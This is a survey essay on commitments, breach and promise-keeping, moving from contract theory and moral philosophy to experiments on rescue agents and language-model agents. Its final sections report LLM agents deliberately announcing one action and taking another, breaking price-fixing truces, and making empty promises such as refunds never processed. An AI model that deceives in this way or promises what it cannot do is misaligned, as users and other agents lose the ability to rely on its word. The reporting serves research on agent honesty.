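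With these thresholds, the parties sometimes keep a contract that both would be better off without. If the seller has an offer of 88 and the buyer has found a price of 22, both stay. If the seller left, it would keep 58 after paying the penalty, instead of earning 52.5, and the buyer would receive the penalty of 30 and pay only 22. On average, though, both still do better with the contract than with none. The buyer pays 44.94 and the seller receives 59.81, so each gains about 5.

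Sandholm and Lesser prove that paid exit can make a deal possible, as it does here, where full commitment would not suit both parties. They also prove that for any full commitment contract, some leveled contract gives both parties a higher expected payoff if either of these conditions holds:

- The buyer has some chance of finding a price below what the seller expects to get elsewhere, and the seller's outside offers have an upper limit.
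- The seller has some chance of finding an offer above what the buyer expects to pay elsewhere, and the buyer's outside prices have a lower limit.

The proof sets one party's penalty so high that it never leaves, so the other has no reason to wait for it to leave first. It then sets the other's penalty so that the first party does equally well on average whether the other leaves or stays. The limits in the two conditions ensure that a high enough penalty exists.

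The results assume that both parties care only about their average payoffs, that their outside offers are independent, and that both know the odds. The last assumption matters most when both may receive offers, because one party's mistaken beliefs about the odds can then hurt the other.

The rules for announcing a departure also affect behaviour. If the parties announce in turn, the second has no reason to wait, but each would rather go second. Sandholm and Lesser suggest that agents exchange encrypted decisions and then the keys, so that neither can react to the other's choice. *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts* (Sandholm and Zhou, 1999) shows that the choice of rules doesn't change the parties' total expected gain if they pick the best price and penalties for each set of rules. This doesn't hold if the agents care about risk. *Algorithms for Optimizing Leveled Commitment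 Contracts* (Sandholm, Sikka and Norden, 1999) gives methods for computing those prices and penalties, and extends them to contracts among more than two agents.

### Negotiating the penalty

A marketplace could set one penalty for backing out of a contract, or it could let the parties negotiate the penalty along with the price. *Negotiation Over Decommitment Penalty* (An and Lesser, 2011) compared the two approaches in simulations. In one set, many agents each had a task they could do themselves or pay another agent to do. The preset penalties were either fixed amounts (0, 10, 20 or 40) or a percentage of the price (10% or 30%). Myopic agents took any deal with an immediate gain, while others considered the competition and their later chances of a contract.

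An and Lesser scored each method by a cost ratio, which compares the outcome with the best possible one. Lower is better.

| Agents | Negotiated penalty | Best preset penalty | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All myopic | 2.16 | 2.53 | 3.84 |
| All looking ahead | 3.11 | 3.55 | 3.84 |
| A random mixture | 2.78 | 3.17 | 3.78 |

Negotiation improved on the best preset penalty by 12% to 15%, and having no penalty was the worst method in every case. In a simpler test with two agents, negotiated terms came close to the maximum total gain even when the agent making the offer considered only its own benefit. The simulations support letting the parties choose their terms, although myopic agents got much of the improvement from having a sensible preset penalty instead of none.

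### Is a promise with a price still a promise?

Hart and Owens hold that a promise gives the buyer the right to decide whether the seller delivers. If so, letting the seller pay to leave seems to take that right away. Shiffrin argues in *The Divergence of Contract and Promise* that people must normally do what they promised, and that paying its value in money isn't enough unless the promisee consents or there is a good reason, such as performance having become impossible. American contract law usually requires only the money. In the worked example, a court would typically order a seller who left to pay the buyer's lost gain of 4 (*expectation damages*) and would add no punishment.

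Some economists defend this rule because it permits "efficient breach", in which the seller breaks the contract only if it gains more than the buyer loses. Shiffrin objects that a morally decent person could not accept this defence, because promises bind even when a better option comes along. In a later article she adds that a buyer cannot force an unwilling seller into a sale, even one that would profit the seller. She asks why the seller should then be able to force the buyer to take money and look for a substitute.

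*The Myth of Efficient Breach*, by the legal scholars Markovits and Schwartz (2011), replies that a seller who pays instead of delivering has broken no promise. They argue that commercial contracts typically oblige the seller either to deliver or to pay the buyer what it would have gained from delivery, so only a seller who does neither is in breach. In Singh's notation, the discharge condition becomes "the service has been provided or the penalty has been paid", and a seller who pays discharges the commitment instead of cancelling it.

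Markovits and Schwartz conclude that commercial parties would choose to promise "deliver or pay", mainly because of how a right to delivery would affect the price. If buyers could insist on delivery, a seller with a better offer would have to pay the buyer for release. Competing sellers would charge more from the start to cover those payments, so buyers would be no better off on average, and both sides would bear the cost of bargaining.

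*Must I Mean What You Think I Should Have Said?* (Shiffrin, 2012) argues that this doesn't show the parties have agreed to an option to pay instead of performing. People who agree that one will paint the other's house could easily have said "paint or pay", but they said "paint". A lower price doesn't prove that the buyer agreed to the option either, since a shop may raise its prices to cover shoplifting without consenting to theft. *To Perform or Pay Damages* (Klass, 2012) likewise finds no good argument that the parties actually intend "deliver or pay". The English jurist Frederick Pollock made a similar point in 1881, writing that a man who orders a coat from his tailor wants the coat and not insurance against not having it.

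Shiffrin's reply is the stronger one for contracts that mention only delivery. By her test, an airline that overbooks breaks its word to a passenger it leaves behind, even if it pays compensation, unless the ticket promised either a seat or a payment. But she accepts that parties may expressly agree on alternatives, as they do in a leveled commitment contract. In an example from Shavell (2009), a contract to clear snow says that the seller needn't do the work if someone steals the equipment, so the seller has no moral duty to do it after a theft.

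Shiffrin holds that nobody can promise something while reserving the right to drop it for any better offer. A contract to deliver or pay 5 meets this condition, since the seller must always do one or the other. If the penalty were zero, the contract would require nothing and would not be a promise.

A contract's wording also affects whether people keep it. In experiments, Wilkinson-Ryan (2010), in *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach?*, found that people were more willing to leave a contract for profit if it named the damages. She suggests that naming them clarifies what each side expects, so leaving doesn't violate the parties' understanding. A buyer who adds a penalty clause for protection may therefore make the seller more likely to leave. However, in one of the studies reported in Wilkinson-Ryan's *Demand for Breach*, 27.9% of participants would not break a contract even for the highest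 payout on offer.

### When paid exit is unsuitable

Letting an agent pay to leave a commitment protects its creditors only if money can make up for what they lose. Shiffrin points out that a homeowner may want a house painted in a particular week, when the work won't disturb other plans, and that money to hire another painter later won't achieve this. She adds that people who are promised performance can plan around it, while people who are promised performance or payment must wait to see which they will get. If a patient needs a drug on Friday, there may be no adequate penalty for failing to deliver it. Markovits and Schwartz themselves limit their argument to commerce, and say it would be a category mistake to offer a friend $50 after cancelling dinner.

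A penalty fixed in advance can also become too small. If the buyer in the worked example hires staff to use the service and now stands to lose 12, a penalty of 5 leaves it 7 short. Sandholm and Lesser allow for penalties that rise over time, which would help if the buyer's losses grow at a predictable rate.

Another problem arises when a party gives up other work to accept the contract. Suppose a seller turns away a reliable customer, who then goes elsewhere, and the buyer later leaves for a cheaper supplier. The seller is left idle. Sandholm and Lesser prove that if the seller's remaining fallback is worth no more than the average price the buyer would pay elsewhere when it leaves, a right to leave can't benefit either side without harming the other. They consider this result narrow, but a small firm that turns away other work for one large customer could easily meet this condition.

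Finally, the debtor may be unable to pay the penalty. If the buyer can collect only 3 of the 5 it is owed, its average gain falls to 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.7, less than the 4 it would have had under full commitment. A buyer dealing with an unfamiliar program, whose owner may be hard to find, could ask for the penalty upfront as a deposit. But a deposit ties up the seller's money and excludes sellers who would have kept their commitments but can't afford it.

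## What should an agent do when a commitment conflicts with another duty?

A seller who drops a buyer for a better-paid job puts its own gain above a duty. Sometimes an agent instead has two duties that conflict, so it will fail somebody whatever it does. Being able to pay a penalty doesn't help it decide whom to fail.

Two promises can conflict. In *Promises and Conflicting Obligations* (Owens 2016), someone promises to have lunch with a friend and later promises to help John move house at the same time. A promise can also conflict with the duties of a role, as when keeping a lunch date would leave one's child waiting at school for a lift home. And it can conflict with what morality requires of everyone. *Commitment* (Liberman and Schroeder 2015) describes someone on the way to meet Alex for lunch who comes across an injured cyclist who urgently needs a lift to hospital.

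The parent's duty to collect the child comes from being a parent, not from a promise. In Singh's scheme, other commitments can override some of a role's duties, but an agent can escape the rest only by giving up the role or leaving the group. Singh calls this "flow down" and links it to conflicts of interest, as when a manager's staff includes his own son. If the duty to treat all staff impartially is of this kind, the manager can't set it aside for his son's sake and has to stop being his son's manager. This is little help in a sudden conflict, since a parent can't give up that role at short notice. Singh also doesn't say which of two commitments should give way when either could. He suggests that deciding this may require a measure of a commitment's strength, which he leaves to others.

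### Does the losing promise still bind?

Suppose the right choice is to help John, even though this means breaking a promise to have lunch with a friend. The promise might then be void. It might still be binding but outweighed, so that breaking it wrongs nobody. Or it might bind in full, so that the agent is right to break it but still wrongs the friend.

One way to test these answers is to ask what the promisor owes the friend afterwards. Jonker (2020), in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, asks what difference it makes that we owe some duties to particular people. Someone who cuts down a redwood for fun may do wrong without wronging anyone, but someone who breaks a promise to help Stephanie move house wrongs Stephanie. Anybody may tell the promisor to turn up, so a right to demand performance isn't what sets her apart. In Jonker's view, she is the proper person to receive an apology and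 redress, and it is she who can forgive. If so, the three answers have different consequences:

| The promise is | Does the promisor owe a warning? | Repair? | An apology for a wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void | Only if the friend would otherwise be left waiting | No | No |
| Binding but outweighed | Yes | Where possible | No |
| Binding in full | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In a passage that Owens quotes, Hobbes says that "a former covenant makes void a later", because someone who has given a right away today can't give it to someone else tomorrow. But if someone promises to have lunch with a friend and then promises to help John move at the same time, it may be right to keep the later promise, since John can't move without help and the friend loses only a lunch. Liberman and Schroeder add that the order of the promises can't settle which one to keep if someone makes both at once, or if they conflict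 only because of something that happens later.

Liberman and Schroeder's examples also count against the view that the less important promise lapses, whichever came first. Suppose you have promised to go to both Ben's and Bill's birthday parties, which turn out to be at the same time, and your promise to Ben matters more. If the conflict had ended your promise to Bill, it would be hard to explain why you should go to his party when Ben cancels. And telling Alex that the cyclist's injury left you with no obligation to her would not be an acceptable apology.

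Owens argues from two cases that a promise still binds in full when it conflicts with another duty. In the first, you don't have enough of a lifesaving drug for a group of equally deserving strangers. You will feel awful about those who die, but if you chose rightly you haven't wronged them, and you might ask for their understanding but not their forgiveness. In the second, you have promised the drug to one group and then discover that it would save more lives elsewhere. Even if you should save the larger number, Owens thinks you wrong the first group and have reason to seek its forgiveness. If a natural disaster had destroyed the drug, you would have nothing to feel guilty about. Owens says a moral reason to break a promise protects you from blame but not from guilt, so it doesn't end the obligation as a physical obstacle would.

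This argument relies on feelings that Owens expects his readers to share, but people also feel guilty about accidents they couldn't have prevented. The drug case is still persuasive because the promise was meant to settle who would get the drug, whereas a promise of lunch isn't meant to settle whether to help an injured stranger. Owens holds that if you promise to go on holiday with a friend, and an injury just beforehand justifies staying at home, the promise no longer binds you and you don't wrong the friend. A stranger's injury seems at least as good a reason as your own. If it is, you owe Alex a phone call and perhaps another lunch, but you haven't wronged her. Whether a justified breach wrongs the promisee would then depend on which reasons the promise excluded, in Raz's sense.

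### Promises to do wrong

A promise to help rob a bank is harder to defend, because the promised act is itself wrong. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius held that nobody has the power to do what is "in itself unlawful", so no promise can oblige anyone to do it. Owens says that Shiffrin and Watson also treat such promises as void, but accept that two otherwise innocent promises can sometimes both bind even when they conflict.

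Owens disagrees. He imagines that he has promised to drive the getaway car but is losing his nerve, and that his accomplices notice and release him before the raid. He thinks he should be relieved, because he has avoided doing wrong. He has already shown himself a coward, so the wrong he avoided must be breaking his word, and breaking it would be wrong only if it bound him. Shiffrin suggests that the real wrong is to represent oneself as taking on an obligation that nobody can take on. But Owens had already done that before his accomplices released him, so it cannot be the wrong he avoided.

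Owens also doubts that anyone can say which promises are void. Emptying a bank vault isn't wrong in itself, since security firms do it under contract. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed that a wicked promise is void because the promisee was at fault for accepting it. Owens replies with a case in which C has promised to lend a book to B, and A, who needs it more, gets C to promise it to A instead. A knows that C can keep the second promise only by wronging B, yet that promise seems valid. Owens doesn't claim that every wicked promise binds, and he accepts that some acts may be too abhorrent for anyone to have an interest in being able to require them.

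The test gives Owens less support here. A driver who backs out should warn the accomplices, who might otherwise get caught in a gunfight, but he would owe that warning to anyone relying on him for their safety. It is harder to believe he owes them an apology, and he surely doesn't owe them the money they failed to steal.

Riedener and Schwind take a middle position in *The Point of Promises*. They hold that every valid promise has a *point*, which is a reason to do the promised thing for the promisee's sake. The promisor communicates this reason, openly or by implication, and the promise strengthens it and protects it against some competing reasons. In one of their examples, Uma promises Theo that she will kill Vincent, who has applied for the same job as Theo. Her duty not to kill already excludes any reason for the murder, so the promise has nothing to strengthen. But its point was to help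 Theo find work, a legitimate aim, so she may owe him some other help, such as proofreading his application. This explains why Uma can't simply abandon a friend she offered to help. The account seems to create too many obligations, though, since by the same reasoning the getaway driver might owe the other bank robbers help in earning the money honestly.

Riedener and Schwind treat conflicting promises in the same way. If Ottoline promises her bicycle first to Bertrand and then to Ludwig, and has equal reason to give it to either, she owes it to Bertrand but may have to offer Ludwig her unicycle. A later promise can take priority if it rests on reasons that the earlier one didn't exclude. Someone who has promised to have coffee with Wilfred may promise to attend a once-in-a-lifetime tea with the Queen instead, but may not reconsider the appeal of having a glass of wine alone.

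### Using a promise to escape a duty

If a promise can make it right to do what would otherwise be second best, an agent might make one to get out of a duty. In *Promising to Do Wrong*, Lin describes a dean, Baker, who can fund one post. History needs it considerably more than Classics, but Classics would hire Baker's cousin. Lin gives the reasons for funding Classics a value of 8 and those for funding History a value of 10, and supposes that keeping a promise adds 5 and breaking one subtracts 5. If Baker promises the post to Classics, funding Classics is worth 8 + 5 = 13 and funding History 10 - 5 = 5, so the promise seems to have made it right to favour the cousin.

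The philosopher Holly Smith's solution is to add nothing for keeping a promise but still subtract 5 for breaking one. Once Baker has promised, funding Classics is worth 8 and funding History is worth 5, so on these numbers Baker should keep the promise. But funding History without having promised would have been worth 10, so Baker should not have made the promise.

Lin rejects this solution because Smith defends it by asking whether keeping or breaking a promise makes a course of action better or worse. In Lin's counterexample, Sandra promises her secretary that she will go to the grocery store on Saturday, gets the day wrong, and goes on Sunday, with hardly any effect on the secretary. Breaking the promise seems to make nothing worse, so by Smith's reasoning it should subtract nothing either. Lin proposes instead that a promise increases the *requiring strength* of the reasons for an act,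 which is their power to make it wrong not to do the act. Reasons also have *justifying strength*, the power to make an otherwise wrong act permissible, and Baker would need a source for that other than the promise. Lin's objection is to Smith's argument, however, and Smith's numbers still describe Baker's position well, since a promise can bind someone who should not have made it.

Riedener and Schwind would call some of these promises void. In their example, Ted and Rachel know that Josh will ask to borrow their car on Friday and that they will be obliged to lend it. Ted promises Rachel that he will take the car to the mechanic on Wednesday, just so that it won't be available. The promise creates no obligation, because its only point is to avoid the obligation to Josh. Baker might still escape this rule by not mentioning the cousin, since a promise's point is the reason the promisor communicates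 for making it.

### What the debtor owes afterwards

Suppose that on Friday the seller uses the van to take a neighbour to hospital instead of delivering the buyer's parcel. The seller still has duties to the buyer. Riedener and Schwind argue that what a promisor owes after a breach depends on whether the promise can still serve its purpose. Nathan promises his children that he will give up tobacco, then smokes a few cigarettes at a party. The promise was meant to protect his health, so he must apologise and not smoke again. Melody promises Lynn to be faithful, then ruins their relationship with a long affair. Staying celibate after they separate would not serve the promise's purpose, so she owes only an apology and perhaps reparation.

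If the buyer wanted the parcel for a birthday on Sunday, the seller must still deliver it on Saturday. If it was for a party on Friday evening, late delivery is useless and the seller should return the money. The legal philosopher John Gardner called this secondary duty a "rational echo" of the original one, because it serves the same reasons as far as is still possible.

This duty doesn't depend on fault. If Norah has promised to return Oscar's book by Saturday, but Helen steals it and doesn't give it back to her until Sunday, Norah must return it to Oscar on Sunday. For the same reason, a seller whose van breaks down should call a courier. The policy-based account of Zhang and colleagues did not require this.

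A warning can reduce the loss. A buyer who hears on Friday morning that the parcel won't arrive can still buy another present, so the seller should call before setting off for the hospital if there is time, and from the waiting room if there isn't.

The idea that promises have a point also gives promisors some freedom over how to keep them. If Eve promises to wear a red jacket so that Joel can spot her at a rally, she may wear an equally conspicuous yellow coat instead, as long as she tells him in time. An agent could abuse this freedom by deciding for itself what the promisee wanted. Riedener and Schwind guard against that by asking what the promisee would reasonably believe about the point, given the promisor's evidence. The promisee still has less authority than on Hart's view, because the obligation ends once its point is gone, even if the promisee insists on performance.

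### A rescue vehicle that may leave its task

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, built programs that face such conflicts. A simulated rescue vehicle moves around a grid with several victims. The user assigns it one victim, and it may come across others on the way. It can carry two people at a time, and it must reach each one before that person's deadline and take them to a safe haven. Some cells are hazardous, and entering one violates a norm.

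They compared five types of agent:

- The *amoral* agent goes straight to the assigned victim and ignores hazards and everyone else.
- The *utilitarian* agent also stops for a nearby victim whenever that raises its utility score.
- The *deontic* agent avoids hazards but doesn't stop for anyone else.
- The *utilitarian-deontic* agent stops for others and avoids hazards.
- The *dutiful* agent does the same, but stops only if it can still rescue the assigned victim in time. It may make one such stop per mission.

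In the paper's illustration, the user assigns the agent to pick up John, a victim, by a deadline, and the vehicle passes near another victim, Sheila, on the way. The utilitarian agent drives through hazards to reach Sheila, while the utilitarian-deontic agent takes a safe route to her, and both miss John's deadline. The dutiful agent determines that it can't help Sheila and still meet the deadline, so it goes to John. Once John is on board, it is free to stop for a third victim, Max.

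Each agent ran the same 1,000 randomly generated missions, on a grid of 20 by 20 cells with five victims and five hazard zones. Every victim had a deadline of 45 time units, and agents considered extra rescues only within five cells. In one version, entering a hazardous cell took six units of time instead of one. In the other, hazards caused no delay but still counted as violations. The second version gave these results:

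| Agent | Rescued the assigned victim |
|---|---|
| Amoral | 100% |
| Utilitarian | 63.3% |
| Deontic | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | 81.1% |

Adding a rule against hazards to the utilitarian agent thus did not make it more likely to rescue the assigned victim, which it did in only half the missions. The dutiful agent, which differs mainly in checking whether it can still complete its task, rescued the assigned victim in four fifths of missions. It also saved more people overall, 1.54 per mission compared with 1.36. Neither agent entered a hazard.

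When hazards also caused delays, the dutiful agent rescued the assigned victim in 81.2% of missions and the deontic agent in 81.3%. The amoral agent's rate was lower, at 72.6%, because its shorter routes through hazards took longer. The utilitarian agent had the lowest rate.

The utilitarian agents abandon John partly because they are short-sighted. Their score gives 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board, and subtracts 100 for each death and smaller amounts for time and hazards. To decide whether to stop, an agent compares its current score with its score just after picking up the new victim. This comparison includes the 50 points for having Sheila on board but leaves out John's death if it comes later. An agent that looked ahead to the end of the mission would count his death. But it would still leave him if it could save two other people instead, so better forecasting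 would not make it keep its commitment.

### When the dutiful rule goes wrong

The dutiful agent follows its rule regardless of how much is at stake. In the experiment, a life depends on each choice, but a delivery agent with the same rule would drive past the injured cyclist if stopping made a parcel late. An agent with this rule would also keep the promised drug for the first group, however many more people it could save elsewhere. Among the options the agent considers, the rule works like a hard constraint and has the same drawback in an emergency.

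The rule also protects the commitment only against other rescues, not against the ban on hazards. When hazards caused no delay, the amoral agent reached the assigned victim in every mission, while the dutiful agent failed in 189 out of 1,000. The deontic agent, which never stops for anyone else, failed equally often, so the failures come from avoiding hazards. Avoiding the hazard zones may justify these failures if the zones are dangerous to the public, but leaving someone to die is plainly wrong if the only risk is to an empty vehicle.

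The formal rule allows a stop only if the agent can still complete its task afterwards. Taken literally, it forbids every stop once the agent can no longer reach John in time, even though stopping would no longer make him worse off. The rule also assumes that the agent can predict whether it will arrive in time. On real roads almost any stop adds some risk of arriving late, so a designer would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, for example by having the agent promise to reach John in time with a stated probability.

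It also matters who the agent owes the rescue to. In Singh's terms, the creditor is the user who assigned the task, and John benefits from it. The assignment resembles an order more than a promise, and Owens thinks orders can conflict with other duties much as promises can. A soldier may be justified in disobeying a foolish order to go into battle and still be obligated to obey it. An order to marry a particular person is void because it has nothing to do with the army's purpose. And no reasonable soldier could treat an order to kill many civilians as somebody else's responsibility.

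Unlike soldiers, the vehicles in the experiment can't question their instructions. They can only move, pick people up and drop them off, so they can't ask the user to release them or report that they have left John behind. A vehicle with a radio could ask whether to go to Sheila first. If there were no time to wait for an answer, it could report its decision immediately so that another vehicle might reach John.

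## Do today's AI agents keep their word?

The dutiful rescue vehicle reaches John because its programmers wrote a rule that puts the assigned task first. Agents built on language models usually have no such rule. They make promises in ordinary sentences, and only testing can show whether they keep them. In experiments published in 2026, researchers looked for agents that break promises because they benefit from doing so, agents that already plan to break a promise when they make it, and agents that promise things they cannot do.

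### Breaking an announcement when it pays

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on six games that economists use to study cooperation. Each player announces an action, sees what the others have announced, and then privately chooses what to do. A player faces no penalty for doing something other than what it announced.

| Game | What each player chooses | The temptation |
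|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | A cheap or an expensive dish, with the bill split equally | Order the expensive dish and let the others help pay |
| Public Goods | How many of 5 tokens to put in a pool, which grows by half and goes to everyone equally | Give nothing |
| Tragedy of the Commons | How many fish to catch, from 0 to 5; if the total exceeds 3 per player, everyone gets nothing | Catch more than a fair share |
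| Volunteer's Dilemma | Whether to volunteer; if nobody does, everyone loses 5 | Leave it to somebody else |
| El Farol Bar | Whether to go out, which pays 10 if fewer than half go and loses 5 otherwise | Go while the others stay at home |
| Weakest Link | How much effort to make, from 0 to 5; the reward depends on the lowest effort | Do no more than the laziest player |

Shi and colleagues put each model's announcement in the prompt, so that every model faced the same situations, in groups of three, four and five players. For example, a prompt might tell a model that it had publicly announced a catch of two fish and that both other players had announced four, and then ask how many fish it would actually catch. The researchers asked each question five times and used the most common answer.

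On average, the models broke their announcements in 56.6% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash did so most often, at 68.2%, and Qwen3-30B least often, at 29.4%. The other seven models ranged from 54.0% to 66.7%. The rate hardly changed with group size but varied greatly between games. Qwen3-235B kept every announcement in the Volunteer's Dilemma with three or four players, but broke more than 80% of them in the El Farol Bar.

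Some of these departures hurt nobody. In the fishing example, the announced catches add up to ten, but the lake can supply only nine. If the model catches the two fish it announced, everyone gets nothing. If it catches only one, it keeps that fish and the others still get their four each. Shi and colleagues count this as a broken promise but call it *win-win*, because the model gains and the group doesn't lose. A *selfish* departure benefits the model at the group's expense, an *altruistic* one helps the group without benefiting the model, and a *sabotaging* one helps neither.

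When a win-win departure was available, the models made one 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% for selfish departures, 27.7% for altruistic ones and 19.3% for sabotaging ones. Shi and colleagues infer that most models are less willing to gain at others' expense, but the comparison is weak evidence of restraint. In Weakest Link, a player that has announced too much effort can gain by matching the lowest effort or by undercutting it. Matching gives a higher payoff, so even a purely selfish player would choose it over undercutting, the selfish departure. In the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, where every profitable departure is selfish, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini made practically all of them.

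These two models behaved in those games as if announcing a choice added no weight to it. A player that always orders the expensive dish breaks its announcement half the time, because half the announcements are for the cheap dish. A player that never gives to the pool breaks five announcements in six, because it keeps only an announcement of zero. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini broke 50% and 83% of their announcements, matching these rates.

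Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the models' explanations for 20,428 departures from what they had announced. About half the explanations did not mention the announcement. They conclude that most of this promise-breaking is unreflective pursuit of the payoff rather than deliberate deception. But the share of explanations that did not mention the announcement ranged from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini, and the overall share falls to 38% without GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. Models were also asked for only "brief reasoning", so they could have considered the announcement without mentioning it.

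### Planning the breach in advance

In that experiment, the models never chose to announce anything. Singh holds that every commitment goes back to something the debtor communicated, and here the prompt supplied the words. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let the agents speak for themselves. Groups of five play the same six games for ten rounds, and each round has three stages:

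1. Each agent privately writes down what it intends to do and what it will announce.
2. The agents make their announcements in turn, and each sees the earlier ones.
3. Each agent sees all the announcements and privately chooses its action.

Afterwards the agents learn what everyone did and rate each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Each agent sees its own ratings when it plans the next round. A breach is *premeditated* if the agent planned one action, announced another and then carried out the plan. It is *impulsive* if the agent announced the action it had planned but took a different one at the last stage.

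This table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public Goods | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link | 15.3% | 0% | 25.0% |

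Every model was reliable in some games and unreliable in others. Claude had a perfect record in Weakest Link, where a player gains nothing by doing less than the others. All the Claude agents made full effort and earned the maximum of 5.

About four in five breaches across these groups were premeditated, including nearly all of those by GPT and Llama in the Diner's Dilemma. The main exception was GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where only 4.5% were premeditated. In that game, an agent may have good reason to change its mind after hearing the others, because whether it is worth volunteering depends on what they say.

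The procedure may exaggerate how much agents plan to deceive. The planning prompt has the agent state separately what it will do and what it will say, which hints that the two might differ. The final prompt then reminds the agent of its private plan. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces the action.

A high rate of broken announcements doesn't always mean that anyone was harmed. In the Diner's Dilemma, the GPT agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2 each. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99, almost the 3 that players get if everyone orders the cheap dish. The Llama agents broke nearly all their announcements, but the other diners were better off than if they had kept them.

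Over the ten rounds, some agents' announcements came to match their actions, though not always because the agents cooperated more. In Public Goods, Claude broke every announcement in the first round and only 8% in the last. Its average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, which means the agents were now putting tokens in the pool. GPT's rate of broken announcements fell from 97% to 5%, but its payoff ended at 5.03, barely above what players get when nobody gives anything, so GPT was now truthfully announcing that it would give almost nothing.

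### When models disagree about what an announcement means

Companies may combine agents that run on different models, so Shi and colleagues also tested mixed groups. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent among four GPT agents earned 0.82 per round, while the GPT agents earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, the Llama agent earned 0.02 and the Claude agents earned 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted all ten rounds.

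Shi and colleagues attribute this to the models reading the announcements differently. Llama acted as if they were binding and tended to order the cheap dish when the others said they would. GPT and Claude treated them as non-binding and ordered the expensive dish whatever Llama said. When only one diner orders the cheap dish, that diner loses 1.80 and each of the others earns 3.20. The average payoffs are consistent with Llama ordering the cheap dish in about a third of rounds with GPT and half of rounds with Claude.

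Llama spoke last, so it heard every other agent's announcement first. But it believed false ones, and its earnings still fell to 0.23 among GPT agents and to -0.10 among Claude agents.

A lone Claude agent among GPT agents earned the same amount as they did. In the first round, both models usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced the expensive dish, and their trust ratings had risen from about 1.3 to about 4. Everyone earned 2 throughout, so a high rating meant only that an agent did what it said, not that it treated the others well.

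Llama sometimes earned more than the other model. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, Llama averaged 4.38 and GPT 1.53. Unequal payoffs also aren't always evidence of exploitation. In the El Farol Bar game, a lone Claude earned 7.40 while four Llama agents earned almost nothing, but the Llama agents mostly stayed at home and earned just as little when they played only each other.

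### Was it a promise at all?

Arguably, none of these agents broke a promise. The rules attached no penalty to a false announcement, and the prompts told each model to maximise its own payout. In the Diner's Dilemma, the expensive dish gives a higher payout whatever the others order, so a player that follows its instructions will ignore what the others say. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) likewise found that messages between agents affected play less in the prisoner's dilemma than in a game where the players mainly needed to coordinate, as cheap-talk theory predicts.

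A promise can be a promise even if nobody enforces it, like a promise to help a friend move house. It matters more whether the agent committed itself to anything or only said what it expected to do. Someone who only makes a prediction, like Owens's friend with the seat on the coach, is free to change plans after giving a warning. An agent that says "I'll order the cheap dish" might also be making only a prediction. That would partly excuse the impulsive breaches, since the games gave agents no chance to warn anyone. It would not excuse the premeditated ones, because even a prediction has to be sincere, and these agents had already decided to do something else.

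Other agents may also rely on an announcement whatever the speaker meant by it, as the lone Llama did to its own disadvantage. But in *Age of LLM* (2026), a war game played by 15 models, the players made many diplomatic offers and almost never trusted one another's, accepting an offer of peace only once in 54 matches. If all agents distrust what others say, announcements can't deceive anyone or help anyone cooperate. In the trust game described earlier, the buyer would stay out and both players would get nothing.

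The objection is therefore right that the 56.6% figure doesn't measure promise-keeping, because those models had made no promises. It is much weaker against agents that wrote a false announcement themselves after planning to act differently.

Agents may also be more likely to keep explicit promises that they choose to make. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), models decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to a group. The Qwen model made 143 explicit promises, such as "I will contribute 15 tokens", and broke 13.3% of them, roughly ten times the rate of any other model. Grok contributed in only 16% of cases when it played without communication, but it deceived others only 0.9% of the time. These results show that high rates of breach are not inevitable, but the games differ too much from those of Shi and colleagues to show that volunteering a promise makes an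 agent keep it.

Newer models have broken agreements in a simulation by Andon Labs in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its competitors, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Vending Times reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. The truce counts are not adjusted for how many agreements each model made, and a model that makes more has more to break. The truces were agreements to coordinate prices, and Claude noted at one point that price-fixing might violate US antitrust law. If Grotius was right that nobody can be bound to do something unlawful, Claude may have owed its competitors nothing. Customers also benefit when such agreements collapse.

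### Promising the impossible

These doubts disappear when a user asks for a reminder and an assistant replies, "I'll remind you tomorrow," because the user has asked for a commitment and received one. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that an older version of Claude, running a real vending machine in Anthropic's office, promised refunds that it never processed. It also said that it would meet customers in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

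Tang and colleagues call a promise an *empty commitment* if the agent has no tools or other means to carry it out. Such a promise fails as soon as the agent makes it, so a checker can detect the failure without waiting for the outcome.

The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests for something to happen later. Users asked for reminders, for news when an event occurred, for a call back from a person, for something to arrive at a later time, or for the assistant to remember a fact in future conversations. The assistant worked in one of five setups. It had no tools, basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, or the basic tools plus one of three additions: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a ticket system for passing work to people.

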